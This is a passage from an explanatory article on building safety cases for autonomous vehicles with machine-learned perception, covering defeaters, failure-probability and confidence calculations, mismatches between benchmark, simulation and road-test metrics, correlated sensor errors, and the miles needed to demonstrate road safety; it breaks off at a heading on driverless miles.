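# Combining reliability evidence from simulation, development tests and real operation in safety cases

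## Safety cases, defeaters and the four environments in which a system is tested

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators and customers in defence, nuclear power and other hazardous industries ask for one before a system goes into service. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". This wording comes from its standard Def Stan 00-056 and appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance for project teams. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives a similar definition but uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe". Both definitions tie the argument to a particular use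 and environment, so a safety case for a delivery robot on a campus does not cover the same robot on a main road.

Engineers who build systems with machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules) usually draw evidence from public benchmarks, their own development tests, simulation and real operation. The results come in different units, such as objects found per image, scenarios passed and crashes per mile. A safety case needs a single conclusion, and safety engineers disagree about how to reach one from such mixed evidence.

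### Claims, arguments, evidence and side claims

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a common way to lay out a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a record of an observation, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. Together they form a tree with the broadest claim at the top.

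Suppose a small delivery vehicle has a camera, and software that must detect pedestrians in the camera's pictures. The top claim for this part of the vehicle might be that the camera detects pedestrians reliably enough for driving in one town centre at 20 km/h. A narrower claim supporting it is that the software finds 98 of every 100 pedestrians in the project's test photographs. The evidence for the narrower claim is a report of a test in which the software found 980 of 1,000 pedestrians.

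The narrower claim follows almost directly from the report, but getting from there to the top claim requires a further statement, such as that the pedestrians in the photographs resemble the ones the vehicle will meet and that a miss rate of 2 in 100 is low enough at that speed. Safety engineers call such a statement a side claim. It gives the reason why the material below supports the claim above, and it needs evidence of its own.

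In an example from software testing, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) supports the claim that a test process is sound with three smaller claims: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. These three claims only suggest the conclusion, but it follows if a side claim adds that nothing else could invalidate the tests. Writing the side claim down also helps critics see where they can challenge the argument.

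### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case. Suppose a reviewer notices that the photographer took all 1,000 pictures on summer afternoons, while the vehicle will also work on winter evenings. The camera may still perform well in the dark, but the test report is no longer a good reason to believe the top claim, because the side claim about resemblance has lost its support. This is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the link between evidence and claim without showing that the claim is false.

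Suppose that in a trial on closed streets the vehicle approaches a person in a wheelchair three times, and the camera log shows no detections. This result is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the claim is false. More photographs will not resolve it, so the engineers have to improve the camera or narrow the claim. The summer-afternoon doubt, in contrast, might be resolved by testing at night.

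Terms vary a little between schools. Goal Structuring Notation, another widely used way to draw safety cases, has the same two kinds of defeater (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence by removing doubts, adds a third, the "undermining" defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines it as an argument that the evidence may be unreliable. An argument that photographs were wrongly labelled would be an example. Bloomfield and Rushby have no separate category for this, and they also count a simple shortage of testing as undercutting.

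*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out a procedure for handling defeaters. A reviewer attaches a doubt to some point in the tree, and somebody then investigates it and builds a small argument underneath. If that argument refutes the doubt, the record stays in the file for later readers. If it confirms the doubt, the engineers must change the case, and perhaps the system, or openly accept a flaw that they judge small enough to tolerate. Until one of these things happens, the claim under attack and every claim above it count as unsupported. A single open question about summer photographs therefore leaves the whole pedestrian case unfinished. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

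Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers still record defeaters inconsistently. They list 16 gaps in these records, including the expertise of whoever raised the doubt and the risk that remains after a fix. In one of their examples, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up.

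### Failure probability, confidence and operational profile

Many claims in a safety case contain a number. A *failure probability* is the chance that the system fails on one demand, meaning one occasion on which it must act correctly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contains a small argument for the safety of a machine-learned cone detector. In testing the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the estimate is:

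106 ÷ (106 + 2,334) = 0.043 failures per cone

A failure probability must be stated with its unit of exposure. Rushby (2017) notes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that a demand can be an hour of operation, a flight or some other measure of exposure. US guidance for airliners gives a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, while early nuclear protection systems typically had to show a failure probability below one in a thousand per demand. To tell which is stricter, we would need to know how often the nuclear plant makes a demand.

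A *confidence level* expresses how strongly the tests support the claimed failure probability. Suppose a system meets 2,995 independent demands in a row without a failure. If its true failure probability were 0.001 per demand, the chance of so long a clean run would be:

0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05

The engineers may then claim a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case of this type and point out that "passed N tests" is very weak evidence, since almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. The claim has to be that the system passed N successive demands and that no other failures occurred.

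Even then, the 95% accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. It depends on the tests being sound and the results being judged correctly. For example, the cone detector was tested on 2,440 cones, and the statistical uncertainty was 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then manually added uncertainty to allow for what they did not know about the quality of the dataset.

Design reviews and proofs can also provide confidence, and Rushby has a simple formula for combining it with test results. If assessors are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and testing shows that it would fail at most once in 100 demands if it did have faults, then its failure probability is at most 0.01 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.001 per demand. He warns that this is a simplification, but it shows that different kinds of evidence can sometimes be combined into one figure. The formula doesn't help with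 the cone detector, because it has already failed 106 times and nobody can have any confidence that it is free of faults.

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Say the pedestrian camera misses 1% of people by day and 20% at night (the figures are invented), and that nine in ten of the people it meets appear by day. The failure probability per pedestrian is then:

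0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

On a test set with equal numbers of day and night pictures, the same camera would miss 0.105 of the pedestrians. Both figures are correct, but only 0.029 applies to service in that town. The confidence calculation also depends on the profile. A run of 2,995 demands without failure supports a claim about real use only if the demands are a random sample of those that occur in real use.

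### The Adelard report and its four environments

In February 2021 the London firm Adelard completed a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They use "template" to mean a partial argument that an engineer adapts to the system at hand. They had fairly modest machines in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass and a surveillance drone. They held two workshops in the summer of 2020 to find defeaters.

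Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a machine-learned sensor has one branch based on how engineers developed the sensor (the data, the training process and the choice of algorithm) and another based on how it behaves in simulated and real trials. The development work might provide an initial belief about the sensor, which the trials then confirm or revise. This reasoning depends on a side claim about the combined confidence. They often omit side claims from their diagrams for brevity, but they include this one and call it "extremely important and technically challenging".

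To assess reliability by itself, they move other matters, such as staff competence and trust in the tools, into a separate part of the case. They then sort the remaining evidence into four layers by the environment it comes from. The results in this table are examples from their report.

| Environment | What engineers test there | Example of a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | Software on a public benchmark | YOLOv3, an object detector, processes at least 20 pictures a second on the COCO photo collection, with a mean average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) of at least 0.5 |
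| Development | The component on data for its actual task | After training on traffic lights, YOLOv3 finds at least 87% of them, and at least 85% of its detections are right |
| Simulated | Software, alone or on its real hardware, in a virtual world | No figure in the tables of example claims |
| Real | The system on a test track, in trials or in service | 110 disengagements (switches from automated to human driving) in 1.4 million miles |

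Each layer of testing provides different evidence. A benchmark result can show that the software is well made and fast enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that it could support a claim about how well a sensor will perform in a particular application. Simulation lets engineers stage accidents safely and repeat them exactly, though the simulated images may be unrealistic. Real trials provide real input, including unexpected events, but are hard to control or repeat. Results can also vary widely within a single layer. One traffic-light detector in the report's survey had an average precision of 0.85 on German images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, even though its training data came from all three countries.

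Real operation gives the most direct evidence, but the claims it could support at the time were weak. The report uses the 110 disengagements to derive an example claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The raw disengagement rate is 79 per million miles, so the claim is close to what would result from treating every disengagement as a crash. The same table gives about 2 crashes per million miles for conventional vehicles in the United States. The report calls its example claims "rather speculative".

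A model for calculating confidence connects the four layers. Each claim in the model is labelled with the property measured, the environment and the evidence. A "confidence calculation" combines these claims into a confidence in the sensor's final reliability. Elsewhere, the report describes a general form of this process, in which engineers begin with a claim that they hold with confidence c1, assess the outstanding doubts, and arrive at a revised confidence c2. A side claim has to justify the method of calculation. Engineers often rely on judgement, working on each doubt until they no longer consider it significant, and then c2 equals c1. For numerical claims, the report points to conservative Bayesian inference, which updates only prior beliefs that an assessor can defend. There is no general method, and Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" "very much a research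 topic".

The calculation uses metrics from different layers, which are "hard to compare and combine". The report treats this as a key challenge and a source of defeaters. For example, the share of traffic lights found and the number of disengagements per mile have no common unit, and they differ in other ways too.

The same difficulty appears in the report's table of defeaters for the sensor, which has 18 rows, each with possible mitigations. An engineer could start on most of them, such as using a hierarchy of simulations and more focused trials when simulation is not realistic enough, or tying metrics to the hazard analysis when they fail to measure safety. But for metrics that are hard to compare and combine, the table lists only "Further research", so this undercutting defeater has no known answer. A safety case whose top claim depended on combining such metrics would have to stay open.

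There are four main views on how to use evidence from different test environments. The strictest is that only operation in the real environment can prove reliability. Another is that engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine laboratory evidence with evidence from real operation, starting from a cautious belief and updating it with each mile of operation. Supporters of simulation would correct its results with a small number of paired tests, in which engineers run the same situation once in simulation and once in reality. Some safety engineers would keep the results separate and weigh them by argument rather than combine them numerically.

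## Why results from the four environments cannot simply be added together

Nearly every test result is a number of failures divided by a number of opportunities to fail, but what counts as a failure or an opportunity differs between a benchmark, a simulator and a road trial.

### What the usual measures count

On benchmarks and development data, engineers compare the software's detections with objects that people have marked in the images. A correct detection is a true positive, a detection of something that isn't there is a false positive, and an object the software misses is a false negative. Two ratios summarise the result:

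precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

A detector with a recall of 0.87 finds 87% of the objects. Its precision could still be poor if it reports many objects that do not exist.

Studies usually judge whether a detection is close enough to count as correct by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Many accept a value of 0.5. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both dimensions scores about 0.5, and so does a box of the right size that is off by 18% in both directions. These errors may not be equally serious when a vehicle has to detect whether a pedestrian has left the kerb.

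The software also attaches a confidence value to each detection, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system acts on it. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the classes of object, and often over several standards for how closely a detection must match an object. On the COCO photo collection, the best detector in the 2021 report had an mAP of 0.588, but 0.766 when an overlap of 0.5 counted as a match. *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset for roadside sensors, matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres, seen from above, not by overlap. Two mAP figures can therefore use different definitions of a missed object.

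Tracking software follows objects through a video. An object is "mostly tracked" if the software follows it for more than 80% of its time in view, and "mostly lost" if it does so for less than 20%. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is 1 minus the error rate, which is the number of misses, false positives and identity switches (when the tracker takes one object for another) divided by the number of objects in all the images.

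In simulation, a common measure is the scenario pass rate, the share of staged situations that the vehicle completes without breaking a stated rule, such as not hitting anything. Another is the minimum time to collision, the shortest time the vehicle had left before impact at any point in the run, assuming everyone continued as they were. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), when the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

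On real roads, the usual measures are disengagements and crashes per mile. The system disengages automatically when it detects a fault or is unsure what to do, and the safety driver disengages it manually to prevent what looks like danger. In California, the lowest disengagement rate that any manufacturer reported fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Crash rates depend on what counts as a crash, and Bloomfield and colleagues give both 2 and 4.7 crashes per million miles for ordinary American driving.

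### Five mismatches

Anyone who adds or averages these results relies on side claims that the results are about the same thing. Those claims may be false in five ways.

| Mismatch | Side claim under attack | Undercutting defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of demand | The failure rate per image determines the failure rate per mile. | Misses may come in long runs, so one rate per image is compatible with very different rates per mile. |
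| What counts as a failure | A failure in one environment corresponds to a failure in the other. | One test may count harmless errors while the other counts only crashes. |
| Mix of situations | Test situations occur in the same proportions as in service. | The test may contain too many easy situations, or too few of the dangerous ones. |
| Version or configuration | All the results describe the system that will go into service. | The results may come from different software, hardware or settings. |
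| Human intervention | The recorded outcome is the one the system would have produced alone. | The driver may have prevented a crash, or may have taken over for no good reason. |

Most of these defeaters fit the "evidence validity" category in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 20 years of literature. The category covers inadequate metrics and incomplete testing, such as setting a drone's maximum wind speed without testing the drone in turbulent wind. The taxonomy also includes the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Public safety cases are scarce, and the taxonomy is based on six safety arguments from ten papers, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they occur.

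### From images to miles

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises how the Adelard template handles the unit of demand. The template has no argument showing how finding traffic lights in 87% of images affects its claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that argument. Suppose a detector misses a traffic light in 13% of images, and each light is in view for 20 images, or one second at 20 images a second. The vehicle fails if the detector misses the light in all 20. If the misses are independent, like throws of a die, the chance of this is:

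0.13^20 ≈ 2 × 10^-18 per traffic light

If misses persist, so that a light missed once is missed throughout, the chance is 0.13 per traffic light. Now suppose that the vehicle meets two traffic lights per mile (an invented figure). The failure rates are:

- with independent misses, 2 × 0.13^20 ≈ 4 × 10^-18 failures per mile
- with persistent misses, 2 × 0.13 = 0.26 failures per mile

The detector's test report is the same in both cases, but the vehicle fails about once in 260 million billion miles in one and about once every four miles in the other.

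Real detectors fall somewhere in between, but even a few persistent misses can cause most of the failures. Suppose the detector always misses one light in 100, perhaps because the light's housing is unusual, and that its misses on the other 99 are independent and occur in about 12% of images. The overall miss rate is still 13%, but the vehicle now fails at one light in 100, or 0.02 times per mile, and nearly all of those failures occur at the light it always misses. To predict failures per mile, an engineer has to know what share of lights the detector persistently misses, which recall does not measure.

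Nor is 0.26 a crash rate, since a vehicle may run a red light and hit nothing. For each kind of dangerous situation, Salay and colleagues multiply three quantities:

crash rate = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate after misperception

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is the chance that, in that situation, the software makes a sequence of errors that could cause dangerous behaviour. The last factor is the chance that such a sequence ends in a crash. The total is the sum of the results for all the situations, plus an allowance for situations the hazard analysis has missed. Engineers can estimate the last factor in simulation by injecting errors and counting the crashes, much as in the vanishing-vehicle experiment.

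Turning the misperception rate per image into the chance of a dangerous sequence requires a formula called a "linking expression". Salay and colleagues let this formula vary with the conditions. They think it reasonable to treat the error in each image as independent when rain makes the software misjudge an oncoming car's position, but when the car's reflective surface is the cause, the same problem recurs in every image. A single conversion factor from images to miles could not account for this difference.

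The length of a dangerous sequence also depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same template to a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. In this case, a demand is closer to a run of 14 images than to a single image, and 14 misses scattered over a minute would probably do no harm.

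Having a large amount of data does not solve the problem either. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) used conservative Bayesian inference to examine a classifier that had made no errors. In their example, the model that assumed independent outcomes gave the most optimistic confidence. Once they allowed some doubt about independence, a longer error-free run first raised confidence and later lowered it towards zero. Confidence fell because even an unreliable classifier can have a very long run of successes in steady, easy conditions. Their results are failure probabilities per classification, and they acknowledge that they have no calibrated way to convert these into miles.

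### Evidence that misses persist

One reason to expect persistence is that consecutive images look much alike. A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and recording 20 images a second moves only 28 centimetres between images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, make what they call an ad hoc assumption that images less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres.

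Bloomfield and colleagues have relevant data from a pedestrian-tracking benchmark called MOT16, which contains 759 tracked people who appear in an average of 240 images each. The most accurate tracker in their table had a recall of 0.756, so it missed people 24.4% of the time. It also "mostly lost" 21.9% of them, meaning it found them in fewer than a fifth of their images. If the misses were independent, almost nobody would be mostly lost. Even for a person in view for only 20 images, the chance of the tracker finding them in fewer than four would be about 2 in 100 million. Bloomfield and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the other trackers, and say that it "casts doubt" on claims that detecting objects across several images improves performance.

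Those figures are now history. MOTChallenge, the website that ranks trackers on this benchmark, lists much better ones from 2025.

| Tracker on MOT16 | Share of appearances missed | Share of people mostly lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate tracker in the 2021 report | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| FastTracker (2025) | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| FeatureSORT (2025) | 13.7% | 13.3% |

The trackers have improved a lot, but their misses are as persistent as before. In each row, the share of people mostly lost is nearly as large as the share of appearances missed. Results are similar on MOT17, a closely related benchmark, where MOTChallenge lists the top-ranked tracker with a recall of 85.4% and 14.8% of people mostly lost. FeatureSORT's miss rate is close to the 13% in the traffic-light example, and the share of people it mostly loses is far closer to the example's answer for persistent misses than to its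 answer for independent misses.

This is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that every miss lasts the whole time an object is in view. A tracker may still find a "mostly lost" person for up to a fifth of their time in view, which could be enough for a slow vehicle to stop. Traffic lights may also be easier to detect than pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a system that detected every red light in its test data within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 metres away. That result is more useful than a recall figure because it is measured per light rather than per image.

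Engineers can directly measure how long misses persist. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small-object detection, reports each object's longest run of consecutive misses as a share of its time in view. Measuring the delivery vehicle's misses of traffic lights in the same way would replace the guess about independence with data.

### Two cameras and the 2% claim

The same question arises when two sensors look at one object. Another example claim in the Adelard report concerns two cameras with different detection algorithms, each with a recall of 0.85. The claim is that both miss a vehicle with a probability of 2%, which comes from multiplying the two miss rates:

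0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225

Bloomfield and colleagues ask for an analysis showing that the failures are independent, and note that the figure will change with the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed.

If the errors are correlated, the product is too low. For two detectors with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their errors, the chance that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

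With r = 0 this gives 2.25%, and with r = 1 it gives 15%, so that the second camera adds nothing. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for neural networks that classified simple images. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting values, it was close to 0.60. For the two cameras, a correlation of that size would give:

0.0225 + 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.099

Both cameras would then miss the same vehicle about 10% of the time, more than four times the claimed figure. The experiments used small academic datasets, so 0.60 is not an estimate for cameras on a road. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation, but not enough to match the benefit of independence. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

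Independence is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a whole system fails at most once in a million demands, engineers need about 3 million demands without a failure. If the system has two independent channels and fails only when both do, fewer than 4,000 failure-free demands on each channel are enough.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on sensor failures being approximately independent to reach a target of one accident in a billion hours. It argues that bad weather affects cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, differently. A camera may miss an object in heavy rain, while a lidar is more likely to report an object that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its beam. A miss by one would then be only weak evidence of a miss by the other. *Sensors, Safety Models and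 A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) also multiplies the failure probabilities of two separate sensing channels, but rejects doing so for the usual design that merges all the sensors into one channel.

Different physics is a good reason to expect a lower correlation between sensors' errors, but sensors can share other weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and bad conditions that interact with worn or misaligned sensors. The resulting errors can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, and the combined system may accept them.

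*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) uses a statistical test to check whether errors in the two channels of a driverless train's obstacle detector occur together, and multiplies the two error rates only if the errors are independent. The channels have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. Fog, sandstorms and snow can still cause both channels to fail. The 2% claim would need a similar analysis, with tests in bad weather as well as good.

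### Differences in failures, situations, versions and drivers

The remaining mismatches would matter even if engineers could convert images to miles perfectly.

A benchmark normally counts every missed object, whether it is a child in the road or a parked car far away. Salay and colleagues count only errors that could lead to dangerous behaviour, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres. Averaging over classes can also mask individual missed objects, so *LFA* (2026), which proposes a way to detect errors while the vehicle is running, avoids mAP as a training signal. It treats an image as an error if the detector misses any object.

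Some measures leave out some errors on purpose. The remaining error rate counts only the wrong answers that a classifier gives with high confidence, on the assumption that the vehicle will do something safe when the classifier is unsure. A classifier that was never confident would therefore have a remaining error rate of zero. In the Adelard survey, some methods kept this rate below 0.1% on German traffic signs while giving confident, correct answers more than 80% of the time. A remaining error rate below 0.1% cannot be compared directly with a miss rate of 13%, because the two measure different things.

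A cautious calculation can also be too optimistic if it ignores the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further successes would restore an assessor's confidence to 95% after a safety monitor failed once following a long run without failures. In one case, an assessor who distinguished false alarms from missed dangers needed about 10 trillion successes, while an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred needed roughly a thousandth as many. With weaker prior evidence about each type of failure, the better-informed assessor could never regain the lost confidence.

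The mix of situations can change a score just as much. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports that one detector, CenterPoint, reaches an mAP of 58% on the driving dataset nuScenes and 33% on TruckScenes. The paper attributes the drop to harder environmental conditions, but TruckScenes also scores large vehicles at distances of up to 150 metres, so some of the difference may come from the scoring rules. The California disengagement reports do not record the type of road, even though a company that drives mostly on motorways is likely to have fewer disengagements than one that drives in crowded streets.

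Software with the same name may differ in version or configuration. In the Adelard tables, "YOLOv3" refers both to a detector trained on everyday photographs and to one trained on traffic lights, so the report includes a separate claim that retraining has not harmed performance. The threshold setting also matters, because average precision covers a range of thresholds while a vehicle in service normally uses one. Two detectors with the same average precision may therefore have different recall on the road. A manufacturer's annual disengagement rate may combine several generations of software, and applying evidence from before an update to the updated software requires a separate argument.

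When a driver intervenes, for example by braking, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done next, which is the observation the safety case needs. Bloomfield and colleagues add that drivers differ in how readily they take over, and that they may do so less often as they come to trust the vehicle. Some manufacturers also leave out disengagements they consider unnecessary. The reported disengagement rate can therefore fall without any change in the vehicle.

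Automatic interventions cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that stops a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. A safe outcome does not prove the intervention was necessary, so an analyst has to use the earlier data to reconstruct what would have happened without it. That reconstruction depends on a model, as does any conversion of disengagements into crashes.

### Why a single score does not help

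If we put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and take an average, the score depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose a vehicle has a recall of 0.87, a scenario pass rate of 0.98, and 79 disengagements per million miles, so that about 0.9999 of its miles are free of disengagements. The average is 0.95, but there is no kind of demand on which this vehicle succeeds 95% of the time. If we count 10,000-mile periods instead of single miles, only about 45% are free of disengagements, assuming that these occur at random, and the average drops to 0.77 for the same vehicle.

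Weighting the results does not solve this problem. Choosing a weight means claiming that a certain amount of one result is worth a certain amount of another, for example that a given number of extra scenario passes makes up for a lower recall. This side claim needs evidence about how both results affect harm. Without that evidence, the original defeater still applies but is harder to see.

Researchers can combine results more loosely when they only want to rank systems. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, combines results from three benchmarks with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, because it treats the first two as a single domain. The survey calls this an "improvisation" and says that one large dataset covering several domains would be better. All three benchmarks use the same tracking measures, whereas a safety case has to combine different ones, such as recall and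 crashes per mile.

A tracker that scores higher on a widely used measure can still be worse for safety. On MOT16, FastTracker has a higher MOTA than FeatureSORT, 79.1% against 78.3%, but FeatureSORT misses about 4,000 fewer appearances of people, and fewer people go mostly untracked. FastTracker scores higher because it has about 4,500 fewer false positives and 1,000 fewer identity switches, and MOTA gives every error the same weight. For a vehicle that brakes gently at a false alarm but may hit a person it misses, FeatureSORT could be the better choice. Engineers can use other scores that give more weight to recall, but they would have to justify the weight for their own vehicle.

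### When a mismatch is harmless

Some differences between environments do not affect the claim. A benchmark result for speed will probably hold for traffic lights too if the hardware is like the vehicle's, because speed usually does not depend on the training data. If the claim is only that a new detector finds more lights than the old one on a fixed set of images, the result does not need to be converted to miles.

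A mismatch is also harmless if it can only make the system look worse than it is. In their case study, Salay and colleagues assume that every dangerous sequence of errors ends in a crash. This overstates the crash rate, but if the result is still low enough, nobody needs to know the exact value. The persistent answer in the traffic-light example can also only overstate the risk. A detector cannot miss a light in all 20 images more often than it misses it in an average one, so 13% is a valid upper limit whether or not the misses are independent. The corresponding limit for the two cameras is 15%. Both limits are far too high for most purposes.

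Missing detail about failures makes no difference if there have been no failures. In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, as long as the monitor had never failed, assessors needed the same number of successes to reach 95% confidence whether or not they had information about failure types.

Engineers can correct for a difference in the mix of situations by reweighting the results, as in the earlier example of the camera that works better by day than at night. They need to have separate results for each situation and know how often each occurs in service. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from weather records and vehicle sales figures. Reweighting works only for situations that the tests covered, so it cannot supply a result for fog if all the tests took place in clear weather.

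## The view that only real operation can prove reliability

The strictest of the four views avoids all but one of the five mismatches because it doesn't require converting any evidence. If the claim is that a vehicle will cause at most a certain number of injuries per mile in a certain city, supporters of this view would run the vehicle in that city and count the injuries. The evidence is then measured in miles of service, and it covers the situations that arise in service and the harm that the claim is about. Nobody is at the wheel, so no safety driver can prevent a crash that the system would have had. The remaining mismatch is a change of version, because companies update their software while the miles add up.

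*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) supplies the main premise, that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If this still holds for driving, benchmarks and simulators can help engineers improve a vehicle, but only real operation can show how often it hurts people.

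### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a vehicle has a chance p of causing a death in any one mile, that p never changes, and that the outcome of one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, engineers need a distance so long that a vehicle exactly at the limit would complete it without a death only 5% of the time:

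(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The earlier figure of 2,995 demands for a failure probability of 0.001 is an example. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the rule to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the distance is:

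3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

The 3 in the rule is also the average number of deaths that a vehicle exactly at the limit would cause over the whole distance. This makes the test hard to pass even for a good vehicle. One that is twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average and would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A vehicle ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the claim can still be proved, but the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

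Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder questions and for more common kinds of harm. All of these are for 95% confidence.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
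| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The vehicle's rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report that strong evidence from before the road tests could cut the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. Anyone who counts only real operation cannot use that earlier evidence.

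### The limits that engineers found in 1993

The difficulty was familiar long before anyone sold rides in driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t0 without failing. Under their model of such ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t0 ÷ (t0 + t)

If t equals t0, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

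Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and by the 130th it was 1,054. That is 3.6 times as long, but reaching it took nearly 12 times as much testing. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so those that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

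In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years. They then extrapolated from data on six programs to see whether repairing faults would shorten the testing. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years would be enough. The exception doesn't help flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, or a car with a camera that takes 20 images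 a second.

These papers do not rule out proving a car's reliability by driving, because the target for cars is much less strict than the one for airliners. The airliner standard is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 0.27 deaths per million hours, or some 270 times that rate. A large fleet can also cover the required distance much faster than the 100 vehicles that Kalra and Paddock assumed.

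### What driverless miles show so far

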